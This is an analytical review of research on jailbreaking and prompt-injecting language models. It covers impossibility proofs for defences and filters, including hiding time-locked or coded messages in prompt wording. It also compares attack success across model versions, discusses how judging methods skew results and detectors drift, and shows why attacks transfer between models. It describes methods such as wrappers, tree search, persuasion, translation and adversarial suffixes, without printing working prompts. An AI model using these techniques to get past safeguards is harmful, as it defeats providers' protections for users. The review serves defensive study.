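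The theorem applies to models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same computation and base their control decisions on the result. It also requires that the architecture have no label of origin that an attacker can't forge. Each meaning must have a practically unlimited number of encodings, and training on a finite number of them must be the only method the developer uses to enforce consistent treatment.

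The origin of a piece of text is hard to determine from its tokens, because the token for "write" has the same vector in an instruction as in a web page. Pant and colleagues found that, for three tokenizers, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages. If two origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for guessing the origin of a single vector is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of vectors from each origin. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. With TV = 0.8, the best guesser is wrong 10% of the time.

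Untrusted text can also influence the control decisions. To compute each new token, the model's attention mechanism forms a weighted sum over the earlier positions, and some of the weight falls on the untrusted text. A model that gave this text no weight couldn't answer a question about an untrusted document.

The last step is that however many encodings the developer includes in training, others remain, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat those the same way as the ones it was trained on. Pant and colleagues conclude that Semantic-Faithful Control must fail somewhere.

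That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Correct behaviour on the training examples leaves open whether the model will behave correctly on an unseen encoding. For example, a model that has learned to refuse everything and use no tools makes the same control decisions for every encoding, and it can still satisfy the theorem's stated assumptions. The argument shows only that a developer can't guarantee the property merely by training on examples and checking them.

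The claim about origins also has a gap, because Pant and colleagues assume without proof that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the deeper layers of the network, where vectors carry information about context. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, where the measured distance between the two kinds of text peaked at 0.91 in layer 8 and fell to 0.76 in the last layer. But this measure can't establish overlap, because two groups that lie close together can have a low score without overlapping.

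### Whether the theorem reaches practical systems

Semantic-Faithful Control isn't quite the same as resistance to prompt injection. A model violates the property if it refuses one version of a harmful request 99.9% of the time and an equivalent version 99.8% of the time, though few developers would worry about that difference. A model that obeyed every injected command, however the attacker encoded it, could still satisfy the property, because adding a command to a web page changes what the page means, and the definition allows the model's decisions to change with it.

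Pant and colleagues also tried five injection techniques on two small open-weight models with strict instructions for a financial service. Both models refused all five. Some responses changed in length or tone, but the researchers acknowledge that these changes don't violate their property. The better evidence comes from earlier experiments they cite, which had already shown that current models can fail in the way the theorem describes. In those experiments, adding meaningless strings to harmful requests turned refusals into compliance.

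The assumptions don't hold for every architecture. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose attention can't carry untrusted text into control decisions, and systems in which a program outside the model makes those decisions. They also exempt systems with unforgeable labels showing where text came from, although by their own reasoning untrusted text can influence a decision even when the model can identify its source.

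The exemption for outside programs matters most for existing products. Suppose the bookshop's assistant can send emails, but a separate program only lets them go to the address on the customer's account. No wording in a web page can change that rule, though an injected instruction might still make the assistant send the customer a misleading email. So the theorem limits what a developer can promise about the model's own judgement, but the developer can still make firm promises about particular actions.

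### Limits on filters

Impossibility results also exist for safeguard classifiers, which theorists usually call filters. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permitted, unless the rules permit every behaviour or none. A filter therefore can't correctly judge all the code that a model might read or write. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, but judging unfamiliar programs is still hard in practice.

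Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a customer and the bookshop assistant agree on a code in which "rain" means the gardener is the murderer and "sun" means the butler is. A filter that sees only the word "rain" can't distinguish a revealed ending from a description of the weather. In general, if the model can apply any reversible code and the recipient may know any such code, every permitted text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that had to catch every encoded version would have to block everything or nothing.

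This result applies to a filter that checks the output without access to the user's code. If the filter also has access to the request, it may detect the agreement to use a code, but analyzing instructions for a complicated code raises the earlier problem of predicting what a program will do. A provider could instead allow only approved outputs, but this would make the model much less useful.

Filters that judge each exchange separately can also miss forbidden information that is spread across several exchanges. The customer could ask in separate conversations whether each suspect is still free at the end of the novel, and work out the murderer from the answers. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controls from computer security, such as monitoring users and limiting their access, because each answer in such a series may be allowed on its own.

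*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters with less computing power than the model they protect. Such filters are common because one as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would need safeguards itself. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take a fairly long computation to open.

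An ordinary prompt can be worded in many ways, and the attacker uses the choice of wording to hide a locked message. The prompt still looks like one from a harmless user. The model recovers the message from the wording, spends the time needed to open it and follows the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the message or even detect it. For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove a related result that holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model.

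These theorems establish that such models exist, but they don't show that a commercial chatbot would decode a message hidden this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they add that weaknesses which looked artificial in cryptography have sometimes led to real thefts. Their result matters most to a customer who puts filters around a model from a supplier they can't audit. It doesn't rule out safeguards that use the model's internal activations, because it assumes a filter without full access to the model's internals.

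A filter can also rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that such a filter can't simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe.

To see why, suppose prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, where a prompt's position is its danger score and any score below 0.5 is safe. The rewriter leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Because it can't make sudden jumps, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe. The failure is minor here, since the rewriter could move every more dangerous prompt down to exactly 0.5.

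For a more serious failure, danger must also rise faster in some direction than the rewriter can reduce it. Some prompts then stay above the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues report that this condition held in two of the three models they tested, the only two in which they found unsafe prompts. The theorem doesn't cover a classifier that blocks prompts outright, because such a classifier makes a sudden jump. It also doesn't cover retraining, output filters or human review.

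### Imperfect defences and their uses

None of these impossibility results sets a minimum attack success rate for the models people use. A defence that failed once in ten million attempts would be compatible with all of them. Pant and colleagues say that they rule out only perfect prevention and that layers of imperfect defences remain valuable. Similarly, no antivirus program can correctly classify every other program, but blocking most malicious software is still useful.

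The case for pessimism depends on attackers searching for failures. Bhatt and colleagues calculate a minimum size for the region of prompts just below the danger threshold. With ten dimensions and a ratio of 0.1 between the relevant distances, this minimum is less than a billionth of a unit volume. A user who chose prompts at random would almost never land in a region that small, but an attacker who can measure how close each attempt came might find it, and could then share the prompt with others. Pant and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the damage that a successful injection can do. They compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code. Engineers spent about three decades adding partial defences against buffer overflows, and each made exploitation harder without ending it.

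The weight each view deserves depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and attackers make a million attempts a month. The bookshop would give away about ten endings a month, which it can probably tolerate. A bank's assistant that can move money would make about ten unauthorised transfers a month. The defence is still worth having for the bank because it stops nearly all the attempts, but the final approval of a transfer should happen outside the model.

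## The same attacks repeated on successive model versions

Researchers have to measure how often an attack will succeed on the next version of a real model, because the theorems about defences don't predict it. Several have run the same attacks on a series of versions. Some reused the same inputs, while others reran the attack procedure to generate new inputs for each version. Reused inputs tend to show larger drops in success rate, because a developer can block a known input without fixing the underlying weakness.

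### Three versions of GPT-3.5

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Many were wrappers, reusable pieces of text to which a user adds a question. They mostly exploited the conflict between following instructions and refusing.

The researchers tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar prompts, and another 129 drawn at random from smaller groups. They combined these with questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and sent them to three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or merely discussing the subject.

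| Success rate | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with no wrapper | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 55 prompts from the largest groups, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Best of the 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 129 prompts from smaller groups, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Best of the 129 | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

The first row is high because the model answered some restricted questions readily. Without any wrapper, the March version answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying but fewer than 1% of those about fraud.

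Success rates barely changed between March and June. By November, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before. Three of the 129 prompts from smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) found that the success rate of handwritten prompts on the same three versions fell from 77.2% to 66.1% and then 51.3%, while the rate for a procedure that wrote new prompts for each version stayed above 80%. The 51.3% is probably much higher than the table's 10.3% average because Takemoto counted a question as answered if any of 24 handwritten prompts worked on it.

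### Recognising the wrapper or removing the weakness

Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as the sum 1 + 1, into the prompts that had stopped working. The November version refused to answer those too. The system must have been reacting to the text around the questions, since better judgement about harmful requests wouldn't make it refuse a simple sum. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

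In the bookshop, this would be like a filter that blocks requests for chapter tables and also blocks a customer's request for a table of opening hours.

The success rates also suggest that the wrappers were being recognized. Wrapped questions were much less likely to get an answer than plain ones, and small changes to the wrappers' wording restored some of the lost success. If OpenAI had only removed the weakness, wrapped questions would have succeeded about as often as plain ones.

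| Test on the November version | Expected if the weakness is gone | Expected if the system recognises the wrapper | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question in an old wrapper | Answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| Restricted question in an old wrapper | About 42% | Below 42% | 10.3% on average |
| Restricted question in the best reworded wrapper | About 42% | Possibly well above 42% | 51.7% to 85.7%, depending on how the wording changed |

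The last row is the best evidence that the weakness was still there. For the best prompts, the wrapper plainly still added something. The averages after rewording are less conclusive, because they rose only to between 26.9% and 38.8%, slightly below the rate for plain questions. Rewording a typical prompt helped the user get past the recognition, but it isn't clear that the wrapper still added anything.

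These tests can't show whether OpenAI trained the model to refuse familiar wrappers or put a separate classifier in front of it. A dated version name identifies the model being tested, but the provider may still change the software around it. Tests of a hosted model under an undated name are harder to interpret, because the provider can replace the model itself during a study.

### Old prompts and new searches on Llama

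An open-weight model's weights stay the same once a researcher has downloaded them, which avoids the problem of silent updates. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attack methods on eight models, three of which were successive small Llama models from Meta. They used 160 questions in 16 categories, and GPT-4 judged the replies. They ran each search procedure separately on each model.

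| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain question) | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Three popular handwritten prompts, average | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| Translation into a less common language | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| Repeated rewording in response to refusals | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| Tree search over rewordings | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Gradient-based search | 56% | 51% | 48% |
| The most successful search in the study | 88% | 88% | 55% |

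The handwritten prompts almost completely stopped working on Llama 3, while most of the searches remained nearly as effective. As with GPT-3.5, the old prompts did worse than plain questions, which suggests that the newer models had learned to refuse the wrappers themselves. If the researchers ran the Llama models without a separate filter, the ability to recognize the wrappers would have to be in the weights. Asking harmless questions in the same wrappers would test more directly whether the models refuse the wrappers themselves.

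The three handwritten prompts came from a public website where they had received the most votes. Anyone preparing training data for a later model could easily have included them, or the many variations that users shared elsewhere. They may also have included the test questions, some of which came from earlier public collections. A model can do well on a test because its developer trained it on that test, even unintentionally.

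The searches also look more durable than they were. On Llama 2, tree search succeeded 13 percentage points more often than asking the question directly. On Llama 3.1, the difference was 4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The advantage of repeated rewording fell from 17 points to 2. Much of the apparently stable success rate may therefore come from questions that the newer model would have answered anyway. The most successful search kept a clear advantage on Llama 3.1, succeeding 55% of the time compared with 39% for direct questions.

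Translation became more effective with each version, and it succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4. Chu and colleagues think that more capable models are exposed to these attacks because they can interpret text that weaker models can't. So an attack that fails on an old model can work on a new one, and a test suite that drops failed attacks would miss this.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. As with the handwritten prompts, success rates were generally lower on newer models, and the decline was clearest within each model family.

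This is good evidence that old attacks lose their effect, but weaker evidence about new ones. The researchers built the 660 attack texts with the help of Llama 2 and GPT-4o-mini, and they appear to have reused the same texts on all 12 targets. An attack tuned to an older model may simply work badly on a newer one. Huang and colleagues also found that attacks had low success rates on some smaller models because those models couldn't follow complicated attack instructions. These models didn't refuse, but their replies were incoherent or off topic.

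### How much the judge can change the result

A model can agree to a harmful request and still give a useless answer. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reply addresses the original request and answers it completely. Under this rule, some methods scored much lower than in their original publications. These methods often rewrite a request or split it up, so the request the model agrees to may differ from the attacker's original.

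To compare judging methods, the researchers sent the 660 attack texts to GPT-4o-mini, discarded the replies that contained refusal phrases, and labelled the remaining 330 by hand. Their published accuracy scores imply that only 73 were real successes. The method Chu and colleagues used would have counted 305. StrongREJECT, another well-known method, would have counted only about 26, 8 of them wrongly. The reported success rate for nearly the same replies could therefore be about 8%, 22% or 92%, depending on the judging method.

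The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chu and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues ran every general-purpose judge on GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4 as the judge, Chu and colleagues found 95% agreement with human labels on 640 randomly chosen replies, but that sample probably contained many plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Their absolute figures for Llama are still probably too high, and the differences between versions are more reliable than the figures themselves.

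Even those differences are reliable only if the judge makes similar mistakes on every version. Suppose an older model refuses a request, while a newer one gives general safety information. If the judge counts that information as a successful attack, the newer model will seem easier to jailbreak, although neither model gave harmful help.

Replacing the judge between tests can also distort the results. When Huang and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT judge on GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, it identified none of the attacks that had really succeeded. A laboratory that updated its judge along with its target could therefore see success rates collapse without any improvement in safety. Huang and colleagues' own method also became less accurate, dropping from 97% to 91%, when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o.

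Results from the two GPT-3.5 studies also suggest a difference in judging. Both tested the November version with the same set of questions and no wrapper. Shen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 41.6%, while Takemoto measured 34.4%, despite allowing 25 tries per question and counting a question as a success if any try worked. More tries should raise the rate, so the judges or the settings must have differed. This doesn't affect either study's trend, because each compared versions using its own measure, but the March figure from one study shouldn't be compared with the November figure from the other.

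### A newer model that was easier to jailbreak

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that a newer version did worse than its predecessor. The study tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the direct successor to Fable 5. Franco heads the security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which develops the attack software used in the study and is not affiliated with Anthropic.

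The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It ran two attacks, tree search and a persuasion attack, in full on all three models. In tree search, an attacking model keeps revising the request in response to the replies, because the target model may refuse one wording and accept another. The persuasion attack relies on a model's readiness to help when a request comes with a plausible reason. It consists of a single attempt, without feedback.

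| Share of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search succeeded | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion succeeded | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Model gave any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search succeeded, where the model replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion succeeded, where the model replied | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

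Fable 5.1 was about three times as vulnerable as Fable 5 on the combined measure. Most of the increase came from persuasion, which had almost never worked on Fable 5.

An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. The same five judged all three targets, but they varied in strictness. One rated 20% of the replies it saw harmful, and the others 58% to 67%, so Franco recalculated the results for every possible threshold. Fable 5 was the most robust model at every threshold, but the order of the other two changed. When one vote was enough, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Opus 4.8 (10.39%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.91%). When all five judges had to agree, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was three times as high as against Opus 4.8, at 4.11% compared with 1.37%.

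Nobody has checked a large sample of these verdicts by hand. In a small sample of persuasion-attack replies that all five judges had rated harmful, about a fifth began with something like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. Someone who read only the opening lines, or searched for stock refusal phrases, would have missed these replies and undercounted successful attacks, whereas counting empty compliance as success overcounts them.

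Fable 5 gave no reply to almost half of the attempts. Franco therefore also calculated success rates for only the attempts that drew a reply, which nearly removed the difference between Opus 4.8 (10.13%) and Fable 5 (9.74%) under tree search. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage there came largely from declining more often. That seems right, but declining is also a form of protection. Each model also replied to a different set of requests, so if Fable 5 replied mainly to the milder ones, the two rates aren't directly comparable. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1 remained about 14 times as vulnerable as Fable 5 even among attempts that drew a reply.

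The most serious weakness in the comparison is that the attacking model changed. One open-weight model attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. A better attacker could have raised the success rate even if the two Fable models were equally robust. The model that guided the tree search also changed.

Franco gives three reasons to think that the difference in attackers doesn't fully explain the results. The two attacking models are similar in size, and they come from the same family. A stronger attacker should also have raised every success rate, but tree search on child-safety requests succeeded less often on Fable 5.1 (5.49% compared with 10.17%). The last reason is the strongest because it shows that the target itself changed in at least one area.

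The remaining argument is that a better attacker should help both procedures about equally, but the increase was far larger for persuasion. Franco adds that the gap under tree search disappears among attempts with a reply, but the study's figures are 9.74% and 12.07%. There is also reason to think a better attacker might help persuasion more, because persuasion depends on a single draft, while tree search can recover from a poor start.

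Franco reasonably defends the direction of the change and treats its size as uncertain. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter, but nobody has done it. Testers would need to record the date and the safeguards in use as well as the model's name, because Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026.

A developer may also accept some added risk in exchange for fewer false positives. Fable 5.1 replied to 76% of the attempts, compared with 56% for Fable 5. Franco points out that a model tuned to be less evasive will score worse on this kind of test. The study can't show whether Anthropic made that choice.

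An overall score also depends on which requests the test contains. Attacks using cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 failed 45.6% of the time, the highest rate for any topic in the study. Fable 5 failed most often of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. The number of requests per topic ranged from 28 to 599, so a different mix could change the averages considerably.

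Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or placing it in a standard template, almost never worked. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1. Both models would have looked almost perfectly safe on a static test made up of such disguises, even though tree search succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests.

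### What happens when the detector stays the same

A safeguard classifier that detects jailbreaks can also go out of date as people switch to prompts it wasn't trained on. The sources of jailbreak prompts change too. Until August 2023, most of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected each month came from Discord and Reddit, but from September more than three quarters came from prompt-sharing websites.

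*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. To create these, the researchers took 76 wrappers from a website where users voted on them, and drew ten for each day. On average, half the draws favoured wrappers with many votes, to represent casual users, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to represent enthusiasts.

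The other jailbreaks came mainly from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after cleaning. Of 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks, only 938 were wrappers that someone could reuse with any harmful request. Many of the rest were role-playing stories written for one purpose. Some of the 129 prompts from smaller groups may also never have been general-purpose jailbreaks, which may affect the earlier results for those prompts.

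Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They assumed that nobody adapts to the detector, so its misses increased only because different wrappers became popular. Real attackers who adapt to it could cause a faster decline.

Retraining prevented most of the decline. Each week, the detector labelled the new requests, and the researchers added those labels to its training data without checking them. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the unchanged one missed about 4%. Weekly retraining on correct labels did no better.

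The method works because popular wrappers change gradually. This week's prompts usually resemble last week's closely enough for the detector to label them correctly, and training on those labels prepares it for the next small change. If a completely new kind of attack appears, the detector may label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. An attacker who knew about the retraining could reinforce the error by repeating an input the detector had missed.

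To find attacks that don't resemble known ones, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a wrapper does. When a model gives a harmful reply, the system separates the suspected wrapper from the request and tries the wrapper with ten other harmful requests. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, it flags the wrapper as a jailbreak.

The second system was less accurate on familiar attacks. With false positives at 1%, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. But it found some machine-generated attacks of a kind absent from the training data. It costs too much to run on every request, so it checks only those that have already produced a harmful reply. The researchers tried the suspected wrappers on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. A provider that did the same could miss a wrapper that worked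 on its own model but failed on Mistral, and would need to retest the wrappers after each update.

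## Attacks built on one model and tried on another

Tests on successive versions of a model show whether an attack survived an update, but they rarely show which shared features let it survive. Researchers study this through transfer, which is whether an attack built on one model works on another. Transfer also determines how much protection a company gets from keeping its weights secret. If attacks transfer well, an attacker can build one on an open-weight model, with white-box access, and then use it on a hosted model that returns only responses.

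Adversarial examples built for one image classifier often fool others, including classifiers with different architectures and training images. This would almost never happen if each model's errors were accidents of its own training.

### The shared-features explanation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples exploit patterns that help identify images but that people can't see. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is a pair of ears or a faint arrangement of pixels. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that disrupts one of those patterns can fool both.

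In their definition, a feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose a feature has an average of 0.5, and small changes to an image can shift f by 0.6 in either direction. Under attack, the average falls to −0.1 and the feature points to the wrong class, so it is useful but not robust.

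To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
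|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with every image of one class moved to the same new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence because its visible features were consistently paired with the wrong label. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will label a real dog "cat". The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the alterations.

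The alterations therefore contained information about the real classes and didn't merely exploit defects in one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the altered images. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. The shared-features explanation predicts this pattern, though five architectures is a small sample.

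The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim it does. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a classifier can't learn anything useful from them. So some attacks exploit features that models share, while others exploit the quirks of one model. The theory explains why the first kind transfers, but not which kind a given search will find.

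Researchers also disagree about what these features are. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), groups that had doubted the results later replicated and extended them, but it remained unclear whether the features are real aspects of the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness under only one kind of training, and proposes that a useful feature should also help models trained by other methods. This objection matters less for transfer between models trained the same way.

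### Text suffixes that transferred unreliably

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that nonsensical suffixes found by gradient-based search on small open-weight models also worked on leading commercial chatbots. Many people concluded that such suffixes would work on almost any model.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that conclusion on 13 open models. They built new suffixes on three groups of models from the 2023 work and measured how much each suffix increased the share of 25 harmful requests that got harmful answers. The suffixes worked on some models, but the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling. Suffixes didn't transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

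The most resistant models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The suffix search succeeded faster and more often against models that, as a group, had learned to refuse by imitating examples, though these models could look equally safe on ordinary tests. One that was trained to imitate Llama 2's responses gave harmful answers to an average of only 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks.

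The zero for Llama 2 is hard to interpret, because the search barely worked on these models even when Meade and colleagues ran it directly on them. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes built on that model raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points, so there was little success to transfer. A better search might have given a different result, since Chu and colleagues used one on a small Llama 2 model and reported far more success.

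Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from either result, because OpenAI might have patched the models or placed filters around them.

In a 2026 comparison, suffixes built on a small open model still had little effect on most of the frontier models tested. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) built prompt-injection suffixes on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and kept the cases in which they worked. The suffixes succeeded between about 22% and 36% of the time on other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded less than 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, because suffixes built for a single task succeeded 1.9% of the time, but those built to work across tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time.

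### Images that broke every model they were built on

The failures were more complete with images. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept images and text. In these models, an image encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small connecting network converts them into a form the language model can use. The researchers adjusted the pixels of an image until the model gave helpful answers to harmful requests.

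Every image jailbroke the model it was built on, usually after fewer than 500 adjustments. Almost none jailbroke a different model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image built on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

These targets weren't robust, since the researchers' direct attacks on each one succeeded easily. A static test using images built on other models would not have shown this.

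Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the search too much freedom. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible forms. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, has about 10^1,900,000. With that many options, a search can find an image that exploits quirks of eight particular models without exploiting anything they share with a ninth.

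This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers often transfer despite similar freedom. Even a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture has about 10^3,780 possible versions when each colour value can change by at most 8 levels. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the way a model passes image information to its language model affects transfer.

### Predicting transfer from internal similarity

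In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one language model will work on another. They reasoned that if jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text internally, models with similar representations should share more weaknesses.

Angell and colleagues measured how similar two models are by checking whether they group the same prompts together. Vectors from two models can't be compared directly, because they may have different lengths and their positions have no common meaning. The researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts, recorded the last token's vector about 80% of the way through the layers, and listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links they share divided by the number that appear in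 either model.

Suppose the measure used only three neighbours. One model places a request for a bread recipe closest to requests about cake, soup and pizza, while another places it closest to cake, soup and yeast. Two of the four distinct neighbours appear in both lists, so the models' similarity for this prompt is 0.5. With 100 neighbours, a similarity of 0.28 means that the models share about 44 neighbours per prompt, whereas two random lists would share about one.

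The researchers compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten responses to each input from every model. A judging model scored each response from 0 to 1. The researchers measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten responses, and counted it as successful on the target model if at least one response scored 0.5 or higher.

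Angell and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 means strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every jailbreak that worked was stronger on the source than every one that failed.

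No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues show this relationship in a chart but don't summarize it with a single number. They count 380 pairs, but because they average the two directions of transfer, only 190 are distinct, and each model appears in 19 of them.

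The AUROC can be high even if few jailbreaks transfer. For example, it would be 1 if only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target and those were the ten strongest on the source. Models in the same family may also share safety training, not just representations, which could produce some of the correlation.

### Raising the similarity by distillation

Angell and colleagues then tried to increase similarity directly through distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In three pairs from different families, they trained the student to imitate its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They also trained each student on 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The teacher never received a harmful request.

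With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to about 59. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation between models of the same family had almost no effect on similarity, possibly because those models were already about as similar as their sizes allowed.

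In all three pairs, a jailbreak's strength on the student became a better predictor of its success on the teacher. This held for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for suffixes newly built on the student. The experiment is better evidence that similarity causes transfer than the comparison of 20 models is, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

The refusals in the training data could explain part of the gain. If they made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful jailbreaks would still count as strong on it, and those would probably do better on any target. Training the same student on the same refusals but on a different teacher's answers would help separate the two effects. The experiment also covered only three pairs, with one training run each and one kind of newly built attack.

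If the result holds more widely, a provider can't prevent transfer just by hiding its model's weights and refusing harmful requests, because an attacker could use the model's ordinary answers alone to make another model a better stand-in for it.

### Why attacks transfer better in one direction

Attacks often transfer better from one model to another than in the opposite direction, even though the similarity between the two models is the same both ways. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes built on Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was the harder of the two to jailbreak.

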